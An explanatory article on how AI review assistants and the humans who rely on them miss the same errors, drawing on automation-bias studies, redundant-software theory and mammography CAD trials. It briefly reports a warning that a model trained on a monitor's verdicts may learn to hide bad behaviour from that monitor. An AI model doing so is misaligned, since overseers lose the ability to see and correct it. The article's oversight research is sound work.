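# Correlated blind spots between AI review assistants and the humans who rely on them

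## How an AI assistant fits into human review

In AI-assisted review, a person judges a piece of work with help from an AI system that points out possible errors. Programmers use it to check code that another AI system wrote, scientists to check papers, and radiologists to check scans. People hope that the reviewer and the AI will catch different errors, so that few get past both. But the reviewer may come to catch mainly what the AI points out, in which case an error the AI misses will probably get past the reviewer too.

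Some terms first. The *overseen model* is the AI system whose output someone is checking. The *assistant* is the AI system that helps with the checking, by marking suspect passages, writing critiques, giving verdicts or fetching evidence. The *reviewer* is the person who makes the final judgment. A *flag* is an assistant's claim that a particular place or statement contains an error, and a *shared miss* is an error that assistant and reviewer both fail to catch. (A radiologist with a scan has no overseen model to check, but the other terms carry over.)

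### One review from start to finish

Suppose that a small charity needs tax receipts for its donors. An employee asks a coding model for a function that adds up one donor's gifts from 1 January through 31 December. The amounts come out of a spreadsheet as text. The model returns this:

```python
def receipt_total(gifts, donor_id, year):
    total = Decimal("0")
    for g in gifts:
        in_year = date(year, 1, 1) <= g.day < date(year, 12, 31)
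        if g.donor_id == donor_id and in_year:
            total += Decimal(g.amount)
    return total
```

The function has two bugs. The line that turns text into a number crashes if the amount contains a comma, as in "1,250.00". The date condition uses "less than" where it needs "less than or equal to", so a gift made on 31 December is left out of the total.

The assistant reads the request and the code and flags only the commas, not the dates. The reviewer reads the flag, tries an amount with a comma, sees the crash and has the model fix it. She then runs the function on three donors from last spring, gets the right totals and approves.

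She took some care, testing the flag before acting on it and running some checks of her own. But she looked first where the flag pointed, and none of her three donors happened to have given on the last day of the year. To catch the date bug, she had to compare the condition with the words "through 31 December" or try a gift on that date. The function returns a plausible number that is too small, and a donor who gave on New Year's Eve gets a receipt that leaves the gift out.

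A single review cannot show whether the assistant caused this miss. The reviewer might have overlooked the sign anyway, since boundary mistakes are easy to miss, or she might have caught it by reading the code line by line if she had worked without the assistant. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparable reviewers who review the same program without the assistant. The *conditional miss rate* is the share of the errors missed by an assistant that the reviewer also misses. The *reliance effect* is that rate minus the rate at which unassisted reviewers miss the same errors.

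### Where the approval goes

Approving a program puts it into use, and at a company that builds AI models, the approval can also shape the next model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its output. People compare or grade the model's answers, and the developer typically trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers receive higher predicted grades.

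Once the reviewer has approved the charity's function, it enters this process as an example of good work. The model was penalized for the comma bug but not for the date bug. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls human feedback critical for aligning AI systems with human values, and adds that checking quality gets harder as the systems take on harder tasks. Feedback therefore becomes more likely to be mistaken where developers most need it to be right.

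Judgments like hers are also used to evaluate AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems across 26 domains, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. If reviewers miss the date bug, the measured error rate is too low, and the score doesn't show by how much.

Human review also plays a part in decisions to release a model. A developer may support such a decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports outside criticism of one safety case. One objection was that the argument relied on human oversight without specifying what that oversight involved in practice. The critics pointed out that AI systems may produce more than people can realistically review, and that reviewers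 can be affected by time pressure, alert fatigue and automation bias.

### Why developers want help with review

Part of the reason is the volume of code that agents write. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' interactions with coding agents, the agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code (code saved into a project's history) in 41% of cases. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) relays accounts that two programmers gave to other researchers. One had seen a week's commits grow from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000, and the other described a backlog because agents produced code faster than people could review it. These are only two anecdotes, but they are consistent with the SWE-chat figure.

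Unaided people already miss a good deal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks in the interface but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had planted these *seeded errors* so that they would know who caught them. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

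Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Their confidence was little help in telling whether a review had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

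The experiment shows that people with the code, the requirements and a way to run their own tests can hand off faulty work and feel sure it is correct. The 61% failure rate is not an estimate for professional code review, because the researchers chose defects that were hard to see and most of the participants were intermediate programmers.

For more capable systems, the argument holds even if human reviewers are attentive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a system gets harder to supervise as its abilities increasingly exceed the supervisor's. Their plan at Google DeepMind therefore uses AI systems to help human overseers.

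There is evidence that AI assistance improves human review. Jain and colleagues found that an AI fact-checking assistant made human raters more accurate, although the kind of assistance mattered. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, found that people working with an assistant generally did better than both unassisted people and the assistant alone. They followed some of its incorrect recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. The question about shared misses concerns the errors that remain.

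### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the code review

Psychologists were studying how automated aids affect human vigilance long before anyone reviewed a language model's output. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied people who monitored a flight with a computer's help. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used the term *automation bias* for errors that people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they let the aid's output replace their own search and judgment.

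The same researchers distinguished two kinds of error. An *omission error* is failing to notice or act on a problem because the aid did not point it out. A *commission error* is following the aid when it is wrong, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it. If the charity's reviewer would have found the date bug on her own, her miss was an omission error. If the assistant had flagged a correct line and she had changed it for that reason, that would have been a commission error.

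*Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, describes the cleanest early test of omission errors. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their symbol passed a waypoint. Half had only these instruments, and the other half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could be wrong or miss events and that the instruments were always accurate.

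The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (about 3%). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the same percentages in its coverage of the published study. The reliance effect was therefore about 38 percentage points. Both groups faced the same six events, so the events' difficulty cannot explain the gap.

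The aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students, so anyone who looked only at total accuracy would have recommended the aid and missed the problem. The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Omission errors were more common, however, among those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring.

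Commission errors were even more frequent. The aid gave six directives that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92. Professionals also made these errors. Aviation Today described a simulated flight in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

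*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the same two categories to present-day AI. One of its examples of omission is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver was watching a movie.

The result about gauges may carry over to code review, even though the students had a joystick task competing for their attention and a code reviewer may be doing only one thing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency about automation to competing tasks. But Romeo and Conti (2025), drawing on earlier reviews in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that automation bias also appears in single tasks and becomes more likely the harder it is to verify that the automation is right. Code review looks worse than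 the cockpit in this respect, because a reviewer can't tell that a program is free of bugs by glancing at it, the way a pilot can see whether a gauge is in the red zone.

Students in the flight experiments missed almost nothing without the aid, which left a lot of room for it to do harm. If unaided reviewers already miss 61% of a set of defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did, an assistant's silence can raise that rate by at most 39 points. Automation bias could therefore explain much less of a high rate of shared misses in code review than the flight experiments suggest.

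### Four routes to a shared miss

An error can get past both the assistant and the reviewer in four ways. The first is *shared difficulty*, where an error is hard for people and machines alike to spot, even when neither sees the other's work. The second is *reliance*, or automation bias, where the assistant flags nothing and the reviewer therefore skips a search that would have found the error. The third is *common training*, where the assistant belongs to the same model family as the overseen model, meaning that the two share a developer, a base model or large parts of their training. The assistant then tends to overlook the kinds of error that the overseen model tends to make. The fourth is *training pressure*, where training pushes the overseen model towards whatever its reviewers approve, so the errors they catch become rarer while those they miss remain.

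Shared difficulty can lead a reviewer and an assistant to miss the same error even if neither influences the other. Both could miss the date bug because a wrong boundary sign is hard for either to notice. Errors differ in how hard they are for people. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who resolved the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If assistants struggle with the same errors, multiplying the two average miss rates will understate how often both miss an error.

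Reliance on an assistant can lead reviewers to miss problems even when the assistant works as described. Skitka's monitoring aid did so, and was reliable on most events but silent on a few. Any imperfect assistant will fail to flag some problems, and a reviewer who has stopped searching will miss them.

Common training can give an assistant the same blind spots as the model it helps oversee, even if the reviewer's habits never change. An assistant that reads "through 31 December" the way the overseen model did will find nothing wrong with the condition. The outside critics of DeepMind's safety case raised a related point when they listed "common-mode correlation", the tendency of many systems to fail in the same way at once, as one of the ways AI systems differ from human employees.

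After many rounds of training in which reviewers reject code that crashes on commas but approve code that omits December gifts, the model writes fewer comma crashes, and date bugs make up a larger share of the remaining errors. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Shah and colleagues warn of a more troubling version, in which a developer uses a monitor's verdicts as a training signal and the system learns to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of stopping it.

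## The probability that assistant and reviewer both miss an error

Suppose a batch of programs contains 1,000 errors. An assistant misses 20% of them, and a reviewer working alone misses 40%. If the reviewer sees the assistant's flags and accepts every correct one, the only errors left are those that both miss. Multiplying the two rates gives 8%, or 80 errors, which looks like a large improvement on the 400 that the reviewer would miss alone.

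Multiplying the assistant's miss rate by the reviewer's gives the probability that both miss an error only if the errors the assistant misses are no harder for the reviewer than the ones it catches. That is unlikely, because the same errors tend to be hard for both. The reviewer's reliance on the assistant can make a joint miss even more likely.

### Two checkers working separately

Suppose half of the 1,000 errors are easy and half are hard. The assistant misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, while the reviewer misses 15% and 65%. The averages are still 20% and 40%. If the two work separately, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their chances of missing it. Both therefore miss 0.75% of the easy errors (about 4 of 500) and 22.75% of the hard ones (about 114 of 500). That makes about 118 shared misses, compared with the 80 found by multiplying the averages,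 although neither checker has influenced the other.

The extra misses arise because an error that the assistant misses is more likely to be hard. Half of all the errors are hard, but 175 of the 200 that the assistant misses are hard, and the reviewer does badly on hard errors. She therefore misses about 59% of the errors that the assistant misses, compared with 40% of all errors.

The same reasoning works for any mix of errors. Let *a(x)* be the probability that the assistant misses error *x*, and *b(x)* the probability that the reviewer misses it. Each can be written as an average plus a deviation from that average. Multiplying *a(x)* by *b(x)* then gives the product of the averages, two terms that contain a single deviation each, and the product of the two deviations. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when one averages over all the errors. This leaves:

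P(both miss) = P(assistant misses) × P(reviewer misses) + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The last term, the covariance, is the average product of the two deviations. On easy errors, the assistant's miss rate is 15 points below its average and the reviewer's is 25 points below hers. On hard errors, both rates are above average by the same amounts. The product is 0.0375 in both cases, which adds 37.5 shared misses per 1,000 errors to the original 80.

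The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the assistant instead missed 35% of the errors that the reviewer finds easy and 5% of those she finds hard. It would still miss 20% overall, but only about 43 errors would get past both. Two assistants with the same accuracy can therefore leave 43 or 118 errors undetected, depending on which errors they catch.

### N-version programming and coincident failures

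Engineers developed this mathematics for redundant software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. N versions cost roughly N times as much as one, so interest came mostly from safety-critical fields. Language models have since made programs cheap enough that people are experimenting with the idea again.

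Much of the appeal of developing several versions of a program came from multiplying small failure probabilities. Salako and Strigini's *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (2013) describes a safety system that works as long as one of its three versions works. If each version fails on at most one in 100 demands (inputs or situations it has to handle), and the versions fail independently, the whole system fails on at most one demand in a million. Showing by testing that a program fails on at most one demand in 100 is cheap, but showing one in a million directly would be very expensive.

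In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) examined when this calculation is legitimate. They imagined a population of programmers who could have written the program, and defined each input's difficulty as the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it. If two programs are drawn independently at random from this population, the probability that both fail is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of the difficulty. This is the covariance formula for two checkers who find the same things hard, since the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

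The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. On average, then, two such programs can do no better than fail independently, and Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. They illustrated this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of double tosses, compared with 25% if they were independent.

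Assuming independence can vastly understate the probability of a joint failure when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five possible demands, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. An average program fails on 0.58% of demands, so if failures were independent, a pair of programs would fail together on 0.00336% of them. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high, because all the failures fall within the same 1% of use.

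The discrepancy can't be nearly as large when reviewers miss errors as often as they do in the 1,000-error example. At worst, the reviewer would miss all 200 errors that the assistant misses, which is 2.5 times the 80 that independence predicts. Multiplying miss rates is a bad way to estimate how many errors get through code review, but the estimate won't be off by a factor of 100 unless unaided reviewers become very good.

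Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, later extended the model to allow negative covariance. They considered teams that use different development methods, so that an input can be difficult for one team and easy for the other, and showed that the resulting versions could in theory fail together less often than independent ones. This gives developers a reason to prefer an assistant that catches what people overlook, even if another assistant catches more errors in total.

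These models all assume that the two parties work in complete isolation, which Salako and Strigini considered unlikely. Two teams may receive the same clarification of a specification and misunderstand it in the same way. Such common influences add another covariance, this time within a single demand. In code review, a misleading comment in the program could have this effect. Suppose that the assistant and the reviewer each miss a certain error 60% of the time if the comment is there and 20% of the time if it isn't, and that half of all programs with this error contain the comment. Each misses it 40% of the time on average, so if their misses were independent, both would miss it 16% of the time. With the comment as their only common influence, both miss it 20% of the time.

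Isolation isn't always best, however. Salako and Strigini point out that correcting a mistake in the specification for both teams removes a cause of failure from both programs, and this can outweigh the added similarity between them. Similarly, showing a reviewer the assistant's flags makes her judgment depend on the assistant's, but without the flags she would overlook many errors the assistant has found.

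### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known experiment on coincident failures dates from the same period. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students in senior and graduate computer science classes write 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

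The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

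Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced only about 126 shared failures, judging from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

The figures for individual pairs are more striking. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases. One of the Irvine programs, which was right on 99.9% of all cases, failed on every one of those 323. Under independence, the expected overlap would have been less than one case. Someone choosing a checker for the Virginia program would have seen an excellent overall record and had no hint that this checker would be wrong every time it was needed. (Two failing programs can still produce different wrong answers, in which case comparing them would reveal a problem.)

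Before their experiment, Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately on a hard intellectual problem tend to make the same mistakes, and they gave the incorrect treatment of boundary conditions as an example. The charity's missing 31 December is such a mistake. One fault in their experiment concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in every case where the second did.

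About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everybody. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests may be more likely to catch faults unique to one programmer, leaving a disproportionate number of common faults.

The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. The researchers said the result might not extend to other applications. Redundancy was still useful. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs using a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

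The experiment is good evidence that capable people can work separately and still make correlated mistakes. It is weaker evidence about people and AI systems, because human programmers wrote all 27 programs. An assistant might struggle with different errors, so measuring the covariance for assistants and reviewers requires data on them.

### Two models of a person working with a machine

The programs in these experiments had no access to one another's output, but a reviewer sees the assistant's flags. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) extends the mathematics to this situation, using the example of a radiologist who reads mammograms with a computer that marks suspicious features. Later experiments have measured how people behave in this setting. The paper proposes two models, one for each of two ways of using the computer.

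In the *parallel detection* model, the radiologist first examines the films alone. She then looks at the computer's marks and gives any feature she had overlooked the same attention as the ones she found herself. A feature escapes detection only if both of them miss it. Deciding whether the feature is likely to be cancer remains her job alone, so there is a second way to fail:

P(cancer missed) = P(both miss the feature) + P(at least one finds it, but she misjudges it)

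The first term follows the covariance formula because the reviewer and the computer search separately. The 1,000-error example leaves out the second term by assuming that she accepts every correct flag.

If this model were accurate, one could measure radiologists and computers separately and calculate how they would do together. Strigini and colleagues doubted that it was accurate. Finding a feature and judging it may not be separate steps in a radiologist's mind, and she may judge a feature differently if the computer found it. Even if she is told to search first, she may search less thoroughly when she knows the computer's marks are coming.

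Their second model is *sequential*. The computer processes the films, and the radiologist then sees the films and the marks together. The model makes no assumption about how the marks affect her. With H for the human and M for the machine, and the vertical bar meaning "given that":

P(H fails) = P(H fails | M succeeds) × P(M succeeds) + P(H fails | M fails) × P(M fails)

Since the machine either succeeds or fails, this can be rearranged:

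P(H fails) = P(H fails | M succeeds) + P(M fails) × *t*

Here *t* is the human's failure rate when the machine fails minus the human's failure rate when the machine succeeds. Improving the machine lowers P(M fails), and the benefit is that reduction multiplied by *t*. If *t* is zero, improving the machine has no benefit. Even with a perfect machine, the human still fails at the rate that applies when the machine succeeds, and only a change in the human's performance can lower that rate.

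Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with invented numbers that they considered realistic in order of magnitude:

| Type of cancer case | Share of cancers in practice | Computer misses | Radiologist misses if the computer missed | Radiologist misses if the computer succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

The radiologist misses 18.9% of the cancers overall. Suppose engineers can cut the computer's miss rate to a tenth of its current value, but only for easy cases or only for difficult ones. Improving the computer on difficult cases lowers the radiologist's overall miss rate to 17.1%, while improving it on easy cases lowers that rate only to 18.7%, even though easy cases are nine times as common.

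The gaps explain the difference. Per 1,000 cancers, the computer misses about 57 fewer with the improvement on easy cases, but the gap there is only 4 points, so the radiologist catches about two more. With the improvement on difficult cases, the computer misses only about 37 fewer, but the gap is 50 points, so she catches about 18 more.

A large *t* can arise even when the assistant has no influence on the reviewer. In the version of the 1,000-error example with separate checkers, the reviewer never sees the assistant's flags, yet she misses nearly 59% of the errors that the assistant misses and just over 35% of those it catches, a gap of about 23 points. Strigini and colleagues warned against reading *t* as a measure of influence and suggested "coherence index" as a safer name. The reliance effect, by contrast, compares assisted with unassisted reviewers.

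The sequential model also predicts the effect of a better machine only if the human's two conditional rates stay the same as the machine improves. Strigini and colleagues noted that readers might unconsciously become less attentive as a machine seemed more dependable. They thought this might not happen in breast screening, because fewer than 1% of the women have cancer and the computer seldom misses a cancer, so readers may never notice an improvement. Code reviewers probably see errors far more often and have more chances to learn how good their assistant is.

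### A better assistant and a less attentive reviewer

Suppose that, with the same 1,000 errors, the reviewer now sees the assistant's flags as she works. She searches less carefully where there is no flag, and her conditional miss rate rises from 59% to 85%. She now misses 170 of the 200 errors that the assistant misses.

Relying on the assistant raises the reviewer's miss rate by about 26 percentage points, or about 52 additional missed errors. Her miss rate of 85% is 45 points above her average unaided rate of 40%, but 19 of those points arise because the errors the assistant leaves behind are harder to catch.

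Even with this much reliance, assisted review lets through fewer than half of the 400 errors she misses alone. This result assumes she accepts every correct flag. If she wrongly dismissed 10% of the 800 correct flags, another 80 errors would survive, for a total of 250.

Now suppose that the developer improves the assistant so that it misses only 10% of the errors. The reviewer comes to trust it more and misses 95% of what it misses. Shared misses fall to 95:

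| Situation | Errors the assistant misses | Share of those that the reviewer also misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Shared difficulty, separate work | 200 | 59% | 118 |
| Shared difficulty and reliance | 200 | 85% | 170 |
| Better assistant, more reliance | 100 | 95% | 95 |

The reviewer has become more dependent on the assistant, but fewer errors get through. How much the reliance effect has grown depends on which errors the better assistant still misses. If it missed half as many easy errors and half as many hard ones, an unaided reviewer would still miss 59% of the errors the assistant missed, and the reliance effect would rise from 26 to 36 percentage points.

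An improvement this large more than offsets the reviewer's lost attention, but a small one might not. If the assistant's miss rate had fallen only from 20% to 18% while the reviewer's conditional rate rose to 95%, there would be 171 shared misses, one more than before. Designers of redundant software face a similar trade-off. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

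If an evaluation reported only the conditional miss rate, the rise from 85% to 95% would look like a setback, even though 75 fewer errors now reach the people who use these programs. A useless assistant would also score well. An assistant that never flags anything misses all 1,000 errors, and the reviewer, searching as she would alone, misses 40% of them. The conditional miss rate is then 40%, far below 95%, and there is no reliance effect, but 400 errors get through.

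Reporting only the errors that both miss hides how little the reviewer now contributes. She caught 30 errors that the first assistant missed, but only 5 that the better one missed. A developer would be wrong to give human review much weight as a second safeguard with the better assistant, since its flags alone would have caught nearly as many errors.

The reviewer's contribution becomes important again when the assistant handles the code badly. Suppose the assistant misses 30% of the errors in an unfamiliar programming language and the reviewer trusts it as much as before. If she misses 95% of the errors that it missed, 285 of 1,000 errors get through. If she still searched as if she were alone, she would miss 59% of those errors, and about 176 would get through.

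## Medical image readers when the computer flags nothing

Strigini and colleagues used invented numbers to illustrate how a radiologist and a computer fail together. The same group, at City University London, then tried to measure how often a radiologist misses a cancer that the computer has missed. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes two experiments that began with this aim.

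Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a medical image. In breast screening, the reviewer is called a *reader*, and is usually a radiologist but sometimes a trained radiographer or breast clinician. The reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A reader's *sensitivity* is the share of cancers they recall, and their *specificity* is the share of healthy cases they don't recall.

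### Twenty cancers that the software missed

The experiments grew out of a large British trial of a tool called R2 ImageChecker. Fifty readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the tool's marks and once without. On average, the marks changed neither sensitivity nor specificity. But the tool missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, placing no marks on nine and marking only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial read all 60 cases with the tool's marks. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% when readers used the tool in the trial.

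Either the tool had misled the first readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same films without the computer's marks. These readers recalled 68%.

Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers judged that six cancers were probably invisible on the films, and the tool had missed all six.

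| What the tool did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Marked only other places, probably invisible cancers removed | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Marked nothing, probably invisible cancers removed | 5 | 33% | 54% |

Across the 14 visible cancers that the tool missed, readers who saw its marks missed about 53% and readers without the marks missed about 38%, a reliance effect of about 15 percentage points. Shared difficulty was at least as important, since readers without the marks missed 38% of these cancers but only 10% of the ones the tool had marked.

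The 15 points may overstate the tool's influence. Readers who saw the tool's marks also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, 81% compared with 90%, and a lack of marks can't explain that. The difference was not statistically significant and was based on ten cancers. But the researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, and the readers who saw marks may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women. If that reluctance lowered their recall of cancers by nine points regardless of what the tool marked, the tool's influence would fall to about 12 points where it marked nothing and about three where it marked the wrong places.

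Having the same readers work with and without the tool avoids this problem. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe a study by Taplin and co-workers in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both ways. With the tool, they recalled more of the visible cancers it had marked and fewer of those it had not. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, though its size does not.

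Two other features of the London experiment make its percentages a poor guide to ordinary practice. Half the cases were cancers, compared with fewer than 1% in screening, and nobody told the readers the tool had become much worse. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had included only one or two unmarked cancers, alongside six to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so readers had good reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers.

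Some readers did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful. The experiment therefore measures how people perform soon after a familiar tool gets worse without warning. The same could happen to a programmer whose assistant is given an unfamiliar kind of code.

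### An average effect of zero

The British trial's null result seems to contradict all this, because any harm from missing marks should have shown up there too, unless something offset it.

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial to look for effects in opposite directions. It defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without marks, and a reader's skill as her sensitivity plus her specificity minus one, also without marks. A reader who recalls cases at random scores zero, and a reader who makes no mistakes scores one. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

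With the tool, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Povyakalo and colleagues concluded that the tool had both helped and harmed detection, and that the trial's average had hidden both effects.

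The harm is the less certain of the two. The evidence for it comes from six readers and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at a plot of the results. They also identified the most skilled readers by their scores without the tool, and anyone who scored well partly through luck would tend to do worse on a second reading, with or without the tool. The researchers thought this had not mattered much because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity, but the relationship narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08).

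An earlier reanalysis of the same trial had guarded against this problem by scoring readers on both sets of readings. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) used the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious spot, and again found signs of harm among the best 10–20% of readers. But the harm involved cancerous areas that the tool had marked correctly, so missing marks can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggested that marks may distract strong readers, or that so many false marks teach them to take a mark on a doubtful spot less seriously.

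The forms also allowed a direct comparison of marked and unmarked areas. When readers used the tool, they became 2.0 points more likely to rate a cancerous area as suspicious if the tool had marked it, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. Averaged over all cancerous areas, the change was close to zero. The 3.7-point drop is better evidence that missing marks did harm than the result for the six strongest readers, but it suggests a much smaller effect than the follow-up experiment did.

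In the trial, both the readers and the tool did much worse on the harder cancers. Without the tool, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the harder ones, while the six strongest readers recalled 92% and 40%. The tool on its own correctly marked 82% and 27%. The gap in the readers' figures is partly built in, because human misses determined which cancers counted as hard. But that definition did not require the tool to do worse on the same cancers, which were the ones where readers most needed help.

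### Searching less or judging differently

A reader can miss a cancer that the computer did not mark because she searched the film less carefully, or because she noticed something odd but decided it was harmless when she saw no mark. Alberdi and colleagues thought that both probably happened in their experiment. Making people search before they see the marks would do little for a reader who finds the cancer and then dismisses it because the computer did not mark it.

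There is direct evidence that readers use the tool's marks to judge what they have already found, even though its makers designed it only to draw attention. *Computer Aided Detection* quotes a reader who would probably recall one case because of the mark, but said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Observers also saw readers treat a missing mark as a reason not to recall. The product's labelling warned against this, but a warning helps only if readers realize they are doing it.

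The same chapter raises the possibility that a reader who knows the computer's marks are coming may be more willing to pass a borderline case at first, because she expects more information. If the case is a cancer and the computer marks nothing, she misses it. A rule against reversing a decision because of a missing mark would not prevent this error, since she searched as carefully as ever and reversed nothing.

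Using the tool made readers in the trial 4.7 points less likely to mark a cancerous area on their paper forms if it had no correct prompt. This suggests that they searched less, because if they had seen these cancers as often as before and only judged them less suspicious, they might have kept marking them but with lower ratings. The forms are only a partial test, however, because the instructions asked readers to mark features that suggested cancer or needed further investigation. A reader who noticed a spot and dismissed it could have left it unmarked.

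Laboratory experiments also suggest that computer aids change people's judgment. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the computer's cue was wrong. They had found the mass, so a failure to search can't explain the error. But the effect appeared in only some of that laboratory's experiments, and its researchers also think a cue draws attention towards one area and away from others.

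Tracking readers' eyes would help separate these explanations, because it would show whether a reader ever looked at the cancer she missed. Asking her where she looked is unlikely to work. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes research in which people examined a scene for three seconds and were then very bad at marking where they had looked. But eye tracking can't show why a reader looked at a cancer and moved on. Researchers would also need to know how she judged the same spot without the computer.

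### Reader studies with newer AI

R2 ImageChecker was on the market by 1998 and produced so many false marks that readers found them distracting. Newer systems use deep learning and can be much more selective. Few studies of them report separately on the cancers the AI missed, but one study of chest X-rays does.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (Ueda, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), nine general physicians and nine radiologists read 312 chest X-rays, 59 of which showed lung cancer. Each reader made a decision alone, then saw the software's output and could change that decision. The software raised the readers' average sensitivity from 49% to 60%, while their specificity stayed about the same.

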